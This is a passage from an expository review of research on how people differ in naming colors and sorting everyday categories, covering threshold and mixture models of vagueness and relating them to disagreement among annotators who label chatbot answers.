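Words that sound different may cover the same colors, so Lindsey and Brown had to match words by their use. They represented each speaker's use of a word as a row of 330 zeros and ones, with a one for every chip the speaker gave that name. They then sorted the rows with k-means, a clustering method that starts with a chosen number of provisional averages and assigns each row to the average it most resembles. The method then recalculates each average from the rows assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Words from unrelated languages end up in the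 same cluster if they cover much the same chips. The clusters gave Lindsey and Brown a common glossary of 11 terms. After translating everyone's answers into this glossary, they could group the speakers by their whole pattern of naming.

The speakers fell into three to six groups, each with its own system of color naming, which Lindsey and Brown call a motif. Each motif uses some of the 11 terms. The same motifs appeared in unrelated languages around the world, and most languages contained more than one. Two neighbors who talk to each other every day may therefore divide up the colors differently.

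A speaker with separate words for green and blue and a neighbor with one word for both have no common boundary to disagree about, just like English and Berinmo speakers. The two peaks in the survey show that many speakers with one word for both choose a blue as its best example, a chip that the first speaker would never call green. If their word were simply "green" with its boundary moved all the way to purple, their best example should still be green.

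K-means clustering divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not there are natural gaps between them. Lindsey and Brown also give a range for the number of motifs, so some motifs may overlap. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words*, which examines how the choice of method affects such results, used the same k-means approach but did not reproduce the way Lindsey and Brown's clusters split and merged again. The exact number of motifs is therefore uncertain. The finding that several systems coexist in one language seems safer, because random slips in naming are unlikely to produce the same few systems in unrelated languages.

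#### Teal in American English

English speakers also differ in how they name colors. In *The color lexicon of American English*, Lindsey and Brown (2014) asked 51 Americans to name each of the World Color Survey's 330 color chips with any single word they liked. Clustering reduced their 122 different words to 20 categories, the eleven basic ones and nine others. The speakers followed two naming patterns, one with green next to blue, as in the World Color Survey, and one with teal between them. Those who followed the teal pattern also agreed well on peach, lavender and maroon. Women used more words than men and were more likely to follow the teal pattern.

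Lindsey and Brown then limited the same people to the basic terms. Most of the additional categories covered chips at the boundaries between basic ones, where people agreed least about the name. Some English speakers thus put a tile between blue and green, the standard example of a shifted boundary, in a category of its own. If they may only answer "blue" or "green", their answers look like those of people who merely draw the line in a different place. An annotator who thinks an answer is tactless but may only call it safe or unsafe has a similar problem.

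#### The Hadza and the choice of chips

Speakers of one language may not share a complete set of color categories. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) defend their earlier study of the Hadza, nomadic hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, in which they showed each person 23 colored tiles. On average, people named only about half of the tiles, and "don't know" was the most common response. The group as a whole still gave the average tile 8.1 different names.

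This variety had some order. When a speaker gave several tiles the same name, 74% of the time those tiles all fell inside one of the color categories that recur in languages around the world. Each speaker had some of these categories but not all, and which ones they had varied from speaker to speaker. Somali speakers named far more of the tiles, 88%, but they also used about eight names per tile, and 85% of their groupings fell inside a single category. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a color vocabulary develops as people talk to one another and gradually settle on which colors belong together and what to call them.

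Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, objects that the tiles differed greatly in saturation. Vivid colors stand out and are easier to name. The most saturated tiles were also typical English reds, oranges, yellows and blues, so a pattern that resembles English categories might come from the choice of tiles. Witzel measured how far each tile's saturation lay from the median of the set. This distance correlated strongly with how many Hadza speakers could name the tile (0.68) and how well they agreed on its name (0.74). Its correlation with agreement among English speakers was similar (0.57).

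Lindsey and colleagues accept that saturation affects whether people name a tile and whether they agree, but reply that it does not explain which tiles a speaker groups together. Only 6% of the Hadza groupings consisted of tiles with equal saturation, and 58% spanned a wide range of saturation, while most covered a narrow range of hues. This reply works well for the groupings but less well for the number of tiles that people could name, which might well have been higher with more vivid tiles. The comparison with universal categories also relies on the World Color Survey, whose chips vary in saturation in the same way.

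The effect of saturation may depend on what researchers measure. *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework* reports new data from the Tsimane' of the Amazon and from speakers of Bolivian Spanish and English. Saturation did not influence its measure, based on how efficiently people could communicate about each color. Among the Hadza, people who live together and speak the same language gave the same tile many different names, or none. This is the Hadza result that matters most here, and it does not depend on color categories being universal.

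### Do different names mean different judgments?

People who use different words may still understand each other. In the communication game, Brown and Lindsey also paired players, so that one had to find a sample from a word the other had chosen. They predicted each pair's success from the two players' own naming, assuming that a player who received "teal" would choose at random among the samples she had called teal, or among all 30 if she had never used the word. Both English and Somali pairs did better than predicted. English speakers used 19 different words for one group of teal samples, yet their partners generally chose suitable colors.

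Counting mismatched names exaggerates how much people differ, because someone who never says "teal" may know what it means and could probably name colors the way someone who uses the word does, if asked. Similarly, an annotator who judges by one set of criteria but understands another may be able to apply either.

People still differ somewhat in how they judge colors when they don't have to name them. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected judgments of similarity among 58 colors, using sets of three. They used some of each person's judgments to build a three-dimensional map in which similar colors lie close together, then tested how well it predicted the rest. A person's own map predicted these remaining judgments better than other people's maps did, and better than the standard color space CIELAB. The differences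 between people were therefore not just random error.

The maps also fell into two clusters. In one, the colors formed more distinct categories, and in the other they blended more continuously. Two chips on either side of a boundary may look quite different to someone with the first kind of map and only slightly different to someone with the second. According to statistical tests, the individual differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be small.

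An earlier experiment also found that color categories influence some people's judgments more than others'. Webster and Kay (2011), in *Color categories and color appearance*, showed people four dots at the corners of a square, with a fifth in the center. One diagonal pair was slightly bluer than the other, and the color of the center dot varied until it seemed to belong equally to both pairs. If the boundary between blue and green had no effect, this balanced color should shift steadily with the corner colors. Otherwise, it should stay close to the boundary whenever the two pairs lay on opposite sides of it.

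Three of eight people showed a significant effect of this kind, and one of the three was Webster. The effect was generally much stronger when people rated how much blue, green, yellow or red a color contained, which requires them to think in color words. How categorical a person seems therefore depends partly on what they are asked to do.

### Four speakers and one tile

Color naming within one language varies in at least three ways: people have different boundaries, different best examples and different sets of categories. None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement over a borderline tile comes from each. An invented case shows why the name of the tile cannot settle it. Four people look at a row of ten chips that runs from green (1) to blue (10):

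| Speaker | Names for the chips | Best green | Best blue | Name for chip 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | green 1–5, blue 6–10 | 2 | 9 | blue |
| Ben: different boundary | green 1–6, blue 7–10 | 2 | 9 | green |
| Carla: different best green | green 1–6, blue 7–10 | 4 | 9 | green |
| Dev: different categories | green 1–4, teal 5–7, blue 8–10 | 2 | 9 | teal |

Ben agrees with Ana about the clear cases but calls one more chip "green". Carla's boundary has also moved, but like Ana's, it is halfway between her best green and her best blue. Ben and Carla agree on the name of every chip, so a researcher can tell them apart only by asking for their best examples. Dev chooses the same best examples as Ana but also uses the word "teal". If the researcher allows only "green" and "blue", Dev may call chips 5 and 6 green, and his answers will then match Ben's in every column. Ana's answer for chip 6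 also needs checking, because the chip is next to her boundary and she may call it green next week.

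## Different cut-offs and different criteria

Researchers who study vague words call the kind of disagreement Ben and Ana have about the tile vagueness in degree. It occurs when people agree on the conditions for using a word but differ on how fully something must meet them. In vagueness in criteria, people differ on the conditions themselves. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, illustrate both with the word "profession". Two people may disagree about whether homemaking is a profession because one thinks a profession must provide an income and the other thinks it must take effort. Two people who both go by effort may still disagree about video game testing because they differ on how much effort a profession must take.

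The names for these two kinds of difference vary. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, reserve "vagueness" for differences in cut-offs and call differences in criteria "ambiguity". One person may judge baldness by the number of hairs and another by how the hairs are spread over the scalp. If they agreed to count hairs, they could still disagree about how few make a man bald.

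The two accounts differ on whether annotators rank answers in the same order. On the shifted-boundary account, each answer *x* has a position *b*(*x*) on a scale that all annotators share, and an annotator with cut-off *t* says yes when *b*(*x*) is above *t*. Apart from chance, annotators differ only in *t*. On the different-category account, some annotators put *x* above *y* and others put *y* above *x*, so no single set of positions fits everyone. People who weigh qualities differently but arrive at the same order count as sharing a scale.

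### Hampton's threshold model

Robins and penguins are equally birds, although robins are more typical examples. Other researchers had concluded that typicality and membership must have different psychological bases. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) argued that both can come from one scale of how similar an item is to a person's idea of the category. Typicality keeps rising with similarity. Membership stays at zero for dissimilar items, rises through the borderline cases and then levels off at one. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to have a membership of one.

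Each person says yes only to items above their own cut-off. Across many people, the share who say yes rises gradually as items get higher on the scale, because it equals the share whose cut-offs lie below the item. If five people have cut-offs at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, an item at 3 gets one yes, an item at 5.5 gets three and an item at 9 gets all five. Hampton compared typicality ratings with yes/no judgments for 482 items in 17 categories, and an S-shaped curve of this kind fitted the data well.

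A good fit to averages does not show that only the cut-offs differ. Hampton describes three things that can vary, between people or between occasions, when people decide whether chess is a sport. They may picture chess as a world championship or as a game with their children, think of sport as competition or as exertion, and use the word "sport" broadly or narrowly. Only the last is a difference in cut-off, so one can accept Hampton's model and still think that many disagreements are about criteria.

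Colors may fit a single scale unusually well. Hampton reports that when people categorized two colors at a time from the boundary between blue and purple, their answers broke the expected order only eight times in nearly 6,000 trials. But in an unpublished study of borderline members of categories such as fruit, Hampton found that people's answers about two items judged together were effectively independent. Anyone with normal vision can see which of two colors is bluer, but it is much less obvious whether an olive is more of a fruit than a pumpkin. "Helpful" is probably more like "fruit" than "blue" in this respect.

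### Nesting and crossing

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they cannot sleep before an exam. Answer 1 only wishes them luck. Answer 2 is warm and sympathetic but suggests nothing beyond an early night. Answer 3 coldly lists six techniques for falling asleep. Answer 4 gives the same list and is also kind. Four annotators say whether each answer is helpful:

| Annotator | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
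|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | no | no | no | yes |
| Ana | no | no | yes | yes |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | no | yes | no | yes |

Ben, Ana and Carla judge the answers by how much useful advice they contain, so they all rank them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Ben is the strictest and Carla the most lenient, so Ana accepts everything Ben accepts, and Carla accepts everything Ana accepts. Psychologists call this nesting a Guttman pattern. If people share one scale and nobody makes an error, only five sets of accepted answers are possible: none, 4 alone, 3 and 4, 2 to 4, or all four. Without a shared scale, 16 sets are possible. With 24 items, a shared scale allows only 25 of almost 17 million sets, so perfect nesting among many people would be hard to explain without one.

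Dev goes by warmth and puts the answers in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. He accepts answer 2 and rejects answer 3, while Ana does the opposite. Different cut-offs on a single scale cannot produce this crossing, because Ana's choice requires answer 3 to be higher than answer 2 on that scale, and Dev's requires it to be lower.

A difference in criteria does not always produce a crossing. Dev's accepted answers nest with Ben's and with Carla's, although neither Ben nor Carla judges by warmth. Ana and Dev also agree that answer 4 is the best and answer 1 the worst. A researcher who showed them only those two answers would have found no disagreement, so agreement about clear cases is weak evidence for a shared scale. A good test needs answers like 2 and 3, which do well by one criterion and badly by another.

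### Crossings that happen by chance

Slips and changes of mind can also produce crossings, even on a shared scale. *A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) cites an earlier study in which 52% of people called a parachute a vehicle and 30% changed their answer when asked again.

Verheyen and colleagues therefore made the cut-off probabilistic. An item far above a person's cut-off almost always gets a yes, an item exactly at the cut-off gets one half the time, and an item far below it rarely does. The formula is the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for tests, where the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the gap is between the item's position and the person's cut-off:

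P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* = *a*(*b* − *t*)

The number *a* sets how sharply people switch from no to yes. Suppose two annotators have the same scale and the same cut-off of 0. Answer 2 is at −0.5, answer 3 is at 0.5, and *a* is 1. Each annotator accepts answer 2 with probability 0.38 and answer 3 with probability 0.62. They will cross on these answers about 11% of the time, although they judge in the same way. If *a* is 4, the rate falls to 2%.

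Chance crossings on a shared scale do have a direction. Among annotators who accept only one of the two answers, the ratio of those who accept 3 to those who accept 2 is

P(yes to 3, no to 2) / P(yes to 2, no to 3) = e^*a*(*b*₃ − *b*₂)

The cut-off cancels out. With *a* equal to 1, the ratio is 2.7, so about 73% of these annotators accept answer 3, whether they are strict or lenient. This is also the Bradley–Terry probability for a difference of 1 in reward scores. On a single scale, yes/no labels and pairwise comparisons can therefore produce the same ranking.

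If half the annotators go by advice and half by warmth, they may accept both answers equally often overall. One scale would fit this pair perfectly well by putting both answers in the same place, so a single pair cannot show whether annotators use different criteria, however many people judge it. Several items can show this, because annotators who accept answer 2 but not answer 3 will also tend to accept other warm answers with little advice. If their choice was only chance, it should not predict their other choices.

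### A separate scale for each group

The mixture model of Verheyen and Storms looks for such patterns. It assumes that people belong to groups with different scales, but the researcher does not know in advance who belongs to which group. For person *c* in group *g*, the probability of saying yes to item *i* is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−*d*), where *d* = *a*<sub>*g*</sub>(*b*<sub>*gi*</sub> − *t*<sub>*c*</sub>)

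The position *b*<sub>*gi*</sub> is how well item *i* meets the criteria of group *g*. Each group has its own positions, so hiking may be above darts in one group and below it in another. Each individual has their own cut-off *t*<sub>*c*</sub>, so members of a group can still differ in strictness. The slope *a*<sub>*g*</sub> is how sharply answers switch from no to yes, and it is the same for everyone in the group.

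A shared slope is a simplification, but some evidence suggests it is a reasonable one. *Most quantifiers have many meanings* found that people differ substantially in which numbers they think quantity words apply to, but differ little in how vague those words are for them, except for "many".

With one group, the mixture model becomes the shifted-boundary account with an allowance for chance. With two or more, it combines both accounts, because people in different groups use different criteria and people in the same group differ in their cut-offs. Adding a group always allows a closer fit, because it adds a position for every item, or 24 positions for a category of 24 items. Verheyen and Storms therefore chose the number of groups with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each additional parameter.

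### How 250 students sorted sports, fish and fruit

The data came from 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven in Belgium. They received lists of 24 items for each of eight categories and circled 1 or 0 to say whether each item belonged. The lists contained clear members, clear nonmembers and borderline cases. Verheyen and Storms fitted the model to each category separately, with one to five groups, so a student could share a group with someone for fish but not for sports.

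| Category | Groups | Share of students in each group | Correlation between the groups' scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | – |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Differences in cut-offs were enough for three of the eight categories. For sports, the BIC fell from 3,531 with one group to 3,290 with two, while for fruits it rose from 3,304 to 3,464. The closest result was for fish, where two groups scored 3,780 and three scored 3,794. Even the smallest group had 52 students, too many to be just a few careless people. The students also came from the same course and answered in the same auditorium, so differences in background or setting are unlikely to explain the groups.

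In one sports group, darts had a position of 0.38 and hiking −1.25. In the other, darts had a position of −0.95 and hiking 0.45. With a slope of 1, a fairly lenient student with a cut-off of −1 would call darts a sport with probability 0.80 and hiking with probability 0.44 in the first group. In the second group, the probabilities would be 0.51 for darts and 0.81 for hiking. A strict student in the first group, with a cut-off of 1, would accept darts with probability 0.35 and hiking with probability 0.10. A stricter cut-off lowers both probabilities but does not change which is higher.

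Hampton and Passanisi's *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* describes two groups among 250 students who judged whether activities were sports. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time and hiking only 40%, and the other did the reverse. Over all the students, hiking and darts came next to each other in how often people called them sports. A single scale gave each of them a probability between those of the two groups, which described neither group well.

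To find out which criteria the groups used, Verheyen and Storms had other students list qualities that matter for each category. Five more students judged which items had which qualities. The researchers then used a statistical method to reduce the qualities to five to seven independent combinations per category, and tested which of these predicted each group's scale. Physical activity mattered to both sports groups. Having rules, taking place indoors and being a solo activity also mattered to the group that favored darts. The combinations explained between 72% and 95% of the variation in the items' positions on the scales, although with only 24 items some of that fit would arise by chance.

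A group can have its own scale and still be wrong. In the fish example, the larger group thought whales were more likely than oysters to be fish, and the smaller group thought the opposite. Zoologists classify neither as fish. Similarly, two groups of annotators could have different criteria for a factually accurate answer and both be mistaken about the facts.

#### The same data on one scale

Three years earlier, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms had fitted the one-scale model to the same students' answers and concluded that it was adequate for all eight categories. They generated 100 artificial datasets from the fitted model, fitted the model to each of them and checked how often the artificial data fitted worse than the real data. A proportion near 0.50 means the real data fit about as well as typical data generated by the model. For sports, the proportion was 0.53. The activities' positions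 on the scale also correlated at 0.98 with 40 other students' ratings of how typical each activity was.

The two findings are compatible. The first test measured how well the one-scale model fitted overall, and it fitted most sports well. The BIC compared it with a two-scale model, which fitted better partly because of four notable exceptions among the 24 activities. An overall test can therefore miss a difference in criteria that affects only a few items. If those are the items developers most need to decide, a good average fit is of little use to them.

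The earlier study also tested whether strictness is a general trait. Of the 28 correlations between students' cut-offs for pairs of categories, 22 were statistically significant, but the highest was only 0.34, for furniture and tools. Someone who is strict about furniture is only slightly more likely to be strict about tools. If annotators are similar, a developer who wants to correct for strictness will need a separate cut-off for each annotator on each question.

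### When a difference in weights becomes a different category

The two sports groups had similar scales, with a correlation of 0.91. Verheyen and Storms point out that a small reordering is enough to separate two groups if both are large. With more students, the BIC would probably detect even smaller differences. Finding more than one group therefore means only that a single scale is not the best description of the data.

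Even with a high correlation, two groups can disagree about the order of many pairs. If the positions in both groups followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.91 would mean that the groups put about 14% of pairs of activities in opposite orders. At 0.73, the correlation for fish, this would rise to 24%. The obvious cases in each list also raise the correlation. Everyone puts tennis near the top and picnicking near the bottom, so a list of only borderline sports would probably show a lower correlation between the same two groups. A developer who asks people to compare answers of similar quality is using something closer to a list of borderline cases.

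How much the annotators' weights differ is not a reliable guide either. Suppose annotators rate each answer about exam nerves out of ten for information and for warmth, then score it by a weighted average of the two. Answer 2 gets 2 for information and 8 for warmth, and answer 3 gets 8 for information and 2 for warmth.

| Weight on information | Score of answer 2 | Score of answer 3 | Higher answer |
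|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2 |

The annotators who put 90% and 60% of the weight on information are further apart than those who put 60% and 40% on it, yet only the second pair rank the answers differently. Whether annotators disagree also depends on the answers. If answer 2 contained more advice and scored 5 for information, the annotator with a weight of 60% would rank it above answer 3 without changing that weight.

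So there is no particular difference in weights at which one category becomes another. A more useful test is whether separate scales predict people's judgments of new answers clearly better than one scale does. This test makes the distinction a matter of degree, and its result depends on the set of answers used, but those are the answers a developer needs scores for.

Like k-means clustering, the mixture model can create separate groups where people's weights vary continuously, as Verheyen and Storms acknowledge. The data also can't show whether the groups have different ideas of sport or emphasize different parts of the same idea. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) repeated the task after a month, and 73% of students changed groups for at least one of six categories.

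A different task and method can lead to many more groups. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered the same 36 questions about one animal or politician twice, and their two answers matched 88% of the time. The researchers allowed for this inconsistency when they grouped people with similar answers, and estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of each concept exist in the population.

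Strictness cannot explain these differences, because choosing the more similar of two animals, like choosing the better of two answers, involves no cut-off. But this method, too, may split a continuous range of opinions into separate versions of a concept. People also answered the same questions more than once in a single session and may have remembered some of their answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are and increase the estimated number of groups. The estimate is good evidence that people differ in more than strictness, but weaker evidence of how many groups there are.

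#### Asking people for their criteria

Asking annotators what they care about might be easier. Hampton and Passanisi tested whether this works for everyday categories, such as sports. People rated how important various features are to a category and how typical various examples are of it. If people's stated criteria determine how they rank examples, two people who agree about the features should also tend to agree about the examples.

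In five samples, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was close to zero, although people's answers to each task were fairly stable over time. This was true even in a sample where the instructions for each task referred to the other. The measures of how similar two people were had only moderate reliability, which would weaken any correlation, but by the researchers' calculation, the four main samples together gave them a 90% chance of detecting even a small effect.

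An annotator who says that warmth matters most may therefore not rank warm answers highest. Some preference datasets collect written reasons, which can suggest criteria to look for, but researchers should also examine annotators' choices to find out whether they use different criteria. In their work on sports, Verheyen and Storms identified groups of respondents from the answers alone, then looked for the qualities that explained the groups.

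### Same criterion, different view of the item

Two annotators may agree that an answer is harmful if it could injure someone, and agree on how much risk is too much, but disagree about how risky a particular answer is. A pharmacist may see a danger that a layperson would miss in an answer about combining two medicines. The pharmacist might reject that answer and accept a rude one, while the layperson does the opposite, even though both would say that they judge by the risk of injury.

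Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms discuss the same problem with professions. People who agree that a profession requires effort may disagree about how much effort video game testing takes. They count this as a difference in criteria because it looks the same in the data, where the item has a different position for each group. They add that researchers would need further evidence to distinguish the two, such as a quality shared by all the items whose positions differ. For annotators, the cause of a disagreement matters more than whether it is called a difference in criteria, because information about the medicines might bring the layperson's answer into line with the pharmacist's but would not change the mind of someone who cares more about rudeness.

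Their study of age also shows how small such differences can be. In it, 1,868 adults in Flanders sorted the same eight lists online. The researchers compared people under 62 with those aged 62 and over, separately for men, for women and for women matched by education. In effect, they compared older and younger people who were equally strict. If the two groups still accepted an item at different rates, the model gave that item a separate position for each group.

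Older people had lower cut-offs on average in 19 of the 24 comparisons, so they tended to accept more items. The difference was reliable in all three analyses only for fish and vegetables. The difference might also reflect a general tendency to say yes, which some surveys have found to increase with age. A lower cut-off and a habit of agreeing look the same in yes/no answers to a single question. A researcher could separate them by asking which items do not belong.

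About three of the 24 items in each category also had different positions for older and younger people. For instance, older men were more inclined to call hunting a sport, and older women were less inclined to call aerobics one. In simulations that assigned people to two groups at random, an average of only 0.02 items differed. Yet the scales of the two age groups correlated at more than 0.99 in every category. By a strict definition, older and younger people use different criteria, but for most practical purposes they share a scale with a few exceptions. It would make more sense to correct those items than to give each age group its own scale.

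### A moved best example

Moving the cut-off does not change the best example on a scale with no upper limit. Hampton gives the example of a bully, who becomes more typical the more aggressive and hateful they are. Even here there may be a limit, because at some point "psychopath" may become a better word. "Harmful" probably works much like "bully". If two annotators consistently choose different answers as the most harmful, they do not share a scale, unless the answers are so close in harmfulness that chance decides between them.

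Other qualities have an ideal amount. Suppose two annotators judge answers only by length, but one thinks 100 words is ideal and the other 300. The first would prefer the 53-word answer to the necklace question and the second the 356-word one, because each prefers the answer closer to their ideal. They rank the two answers in opposite orders, so they fit the different-category account, even though both would say they look for the right length.

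Two people can disagree about the best example of a category without their yes/no labels crossing. Ana and Carla chose different best greens from the row of color chips, but one person's green labels all fall within the other's, so they seem to differ only in where they put the boundary. Collecting more yes/no labels would not reveal the disagreement, because both best greens are well inside the category for both people. Asking each of them to compare those two chips directly would reveal it.

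## Do people agree on clear cases, and with themselves?

The shifted-boundary account assumes that people agree about clear cases and that each person's cut-off stays in roughly the same place. If Ana is stricter than Ben on Monday and more lenient than him on Friday, a developer gains nothing by treating her as the stricter annotator. A single round of yes/no labels cannot test either assumption, but studies of faces, animals and everyday categories come closer to doing so.

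### Clearly happy faces

Researchers who pick the clear cases for an experiment may only be testing whether other people share their idea of a clear case. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, had participants find the clear cases instead. They used Chernoff faces, simple cartoon faces that vary in eight features, such as the shape of the mouth and the height of the eyes. Each of the 253 participants had one of three goals: to make faces look as happy as possible, to make them look as sad as possible, or to make it as unclear as possible whether they were happy.

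The search method comes from *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020). One person sees a random face and changes a single feature with a slider. The next person starts from the result and changes another feature, and so on until all eight features have been adjusted. Each chain of adjustments went through ten such rounds. A chain keeps moving among faces that suit the goal instead of settling on one, and the faces that more people would choose appear more often.

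Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces. Each person saw 20 and used six sliders to show how happy, surprised, sad, angry, afraid and disgusted each face looked. Liu and colleagues rescaled every person's ratings of each emotion to the same average and spread, so that a habit of pushing the slider far to one side would not count as disagreement.

They averaged the ratings for happy and surprised into a positive score, and the other four into a negative score. They measured the disagreement between two people about a face as the distance between their pairs of scores. If Ana's scores are 0.9 and −0.2 and Ben's are 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5. The average distance was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, 0.72 for happy ones and 0.71 for sad ones.

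People therefore agreed more about the clear faces, as the shifted-boundary account predicts, but those faces still produced about four fifths as much disagreement as the ambiguous ones. Some of this disagreement must come from imprecise use of the sliders, because two people who see a face the same way will rarely give it identical ratings, and every mismatch adds to the distance.

When Liu and colleagues looked only at ratings of "happy", they found the reverse, with ratings varying more for clearly happy faces than for ambiguous ones. Ratings of "sad" varied slightly less for clearly sad faces than for ambiguous ones. People can agree more about whether a face is positive and less about how happy it is, since one person may see delight where another sees mild contentment.

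A simpler explanation is that people use high ratings differently. One person may push the slider to the end for any smile, while another does so only for an extremely happy face. Liu and colleagues reply that they had already rescaled the ratings, and that higher ratings did not always come with more variation. As average ratings rose, ratings of "sad" varied a little more among the sad faces, but ratings of "happy" varied less among the happy faces.

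This reply is only partly convincing. Rescaling gives everyone's ratings the same average and spread, but people can still differ in how often they use the top of the scale. The result for happy faces also gives some support to the view Liu and colleagues question, because the happier a face looked to people in general, the more they agreed about it.

Their disagreement was also about degree. Two people may both be sure that a face is happy and still put the slider in different places. Raters agreed more about which emotions a face did not show. For happy faces, the typical standard deviation was 0.46 for ratings of "sad" and 0.59 for ratings of "happy". The lower limit of the scale may have contributed to this, because nobody could rate a face below "not sad".

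To find out whether people share a best example of a happy face, a researcher would need to know which face each person finds happiest. *Gibbs Sampling with People* describes chains that one person completes alone, which could show this. Liu and colleagues passed their chains from person to person, so each face combines several people's choices. They acknowledge that this may hide individual differences.

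### How many ideas of a penguin?

Marti and colleagues estimated that there are ten to thirty versions of each concept. This seems a more serious problem for the idea that people agree on clear cases, but the number depends on how finely the method divides people.

Their statistical model treated each person's 36 choices as that person's concept and grouped people whose choices were similar. The model is biased toward few groups, but it adds a new group when someone's choices fit the existing groups too poorly.

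A noise setting, *α*, determines how bad a fit the model tolerates. On average, two members of the same group give the same answer to a question with probability

P(same answer) = (1 + *α*) / (1 + 2*α*)

Marti and colleagues set *α* to 0.16, which makes this probability 0.88, to match how often participants repeated their own answers. Two people therefore count as having the same concept only if their answers match about as well as one person's repeated answers within a session. If the researchers had retested participants after a month and found that they repeated only 75% of their answers, *α* would have been 0.5. The model would then have allowed more mismatches within a group and probably found fewer groups. Asking more questions would probably have produced more groups, as Marti and colleagues note, because it would reveal smaller differences.

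With 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample missed, the researchers used a formula that ecologists developed for estimating the number of unseen species. In its basic form, it adds about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of groups found, where *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. If 100 people form ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate is about 14. Groups of one strongly affect the estimate, and a participant who clicked at random would probably end up in one. Marti and colleagues excluded nobody from the analysis.

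Rare versions matter less to the chance that two people share a concept, which is the sum of the squares of each group's share of people. If three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of people, the chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, puts the chance for penguins at around 12%, about what eight equal groups would give. Penguins are an extreme case, since the paper gives a range of 14% to 70% for animals.

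Marti and colleagues also report that two random people agreed on 50% of the questions on average, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the concept. The lower figures cannot be plain percentages of matching answers, because when a large group chooses between two options, random pairs match at least about half the time, even if the group is evenly split. This makes the 50% hard to compare with the 88% for repeated answers.

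These results don't mean that people disagree about which birds are penguins. "There's something that's shared," the psychologist Susan Gelman told Scientific American. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes/no questions about the same animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The number of versions was similar to that in the first experiment, and people again repeated most of their answers (86%).

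Similarly, two annotators might agree about which answers are harmful but disagree about which of two harmful answers is worse. They may not notice that they disagree. Participants in the first experiment usually expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did.

### The same students a month later

Verheyen and colleagues waited about a month before repeating their sorting task with 60 students, which made the students less likely to remember their first answers. Some of the 132 questions were about fish, sports and tools, and others were about categories people make up for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house or ways to travel from Brussels to London.

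The students changed 16% of their answers about the ordinary categories and 19% about the others. Only eight items received the same answer twice from every student, and all eight were clear members: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axes, hammers and, for the burning house, people. This is a strict test, because one changed answer from one student disqualified an item. The lists contained mainly borderline cases, so the students probably changed more of their answers than they would have for a more ordinary set of items.

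Researchers had usually assumed that a person who changes an answer has moved their cut-off. A change could also be due to chance or to different criteria. These causes leave different patterns across a whole list:

| What differs in the second session | Expected pattern in the answers |
|---|---|
| Only chance | Changes in both directions, mostly on items near the cut-off |
| A higher cut-off | Changes mainly from yes to no |
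| Different criteria | Related changes, such as darts and chess from yes to no and hiking from no to yes |

Verheyen and colleagues looked for changes in criteria using the mixture model, which sorts people into groups with different scales. They entered each student's two sessions as if from different people, added answers from about 250 students in earlier studies, and checked whether the model put both sessions in the same group.

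Although 73% of students changed groups for at least one category, changes occurred in only 67 of 360 cases (60 students with six categories each), or 19%. If each student had a 19% chance of changing in each category, independently of the others, about 71% would change at least once. Tools had the most changes, with 17 students, and transport the fewest, with seven.

Still, the students who changed groups usually fitted one group well in the first session and the other well in the second. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that people know several meanings of a word and do not always use the same one. Someone may think of fish as a zoological class on one day and as seafood on another. Someone planning a journey may care more about comfort at one time and about speed at another.

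They acknowledge that they probably overestimate how common this is, because they chose categories in which earlier students had already formed two groups. A student whose answers vary at random will sometimes end up in the other group, and the article does not compare the number of changes with the number expected by chance alone. It also does not report how far the students' cut-offs moved, so we can't tell how steady the cut-offs are.

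People also seem to change their criteria when they compare two options, where there is no cut-off to move. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a study in which people chose between two patients who both needed a kidney, making 60 such choices in each of ten daily sessions. The weights that many participants gave to the patients' characteristics varied significantly from one session to another.

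### Similar requests, different ratings

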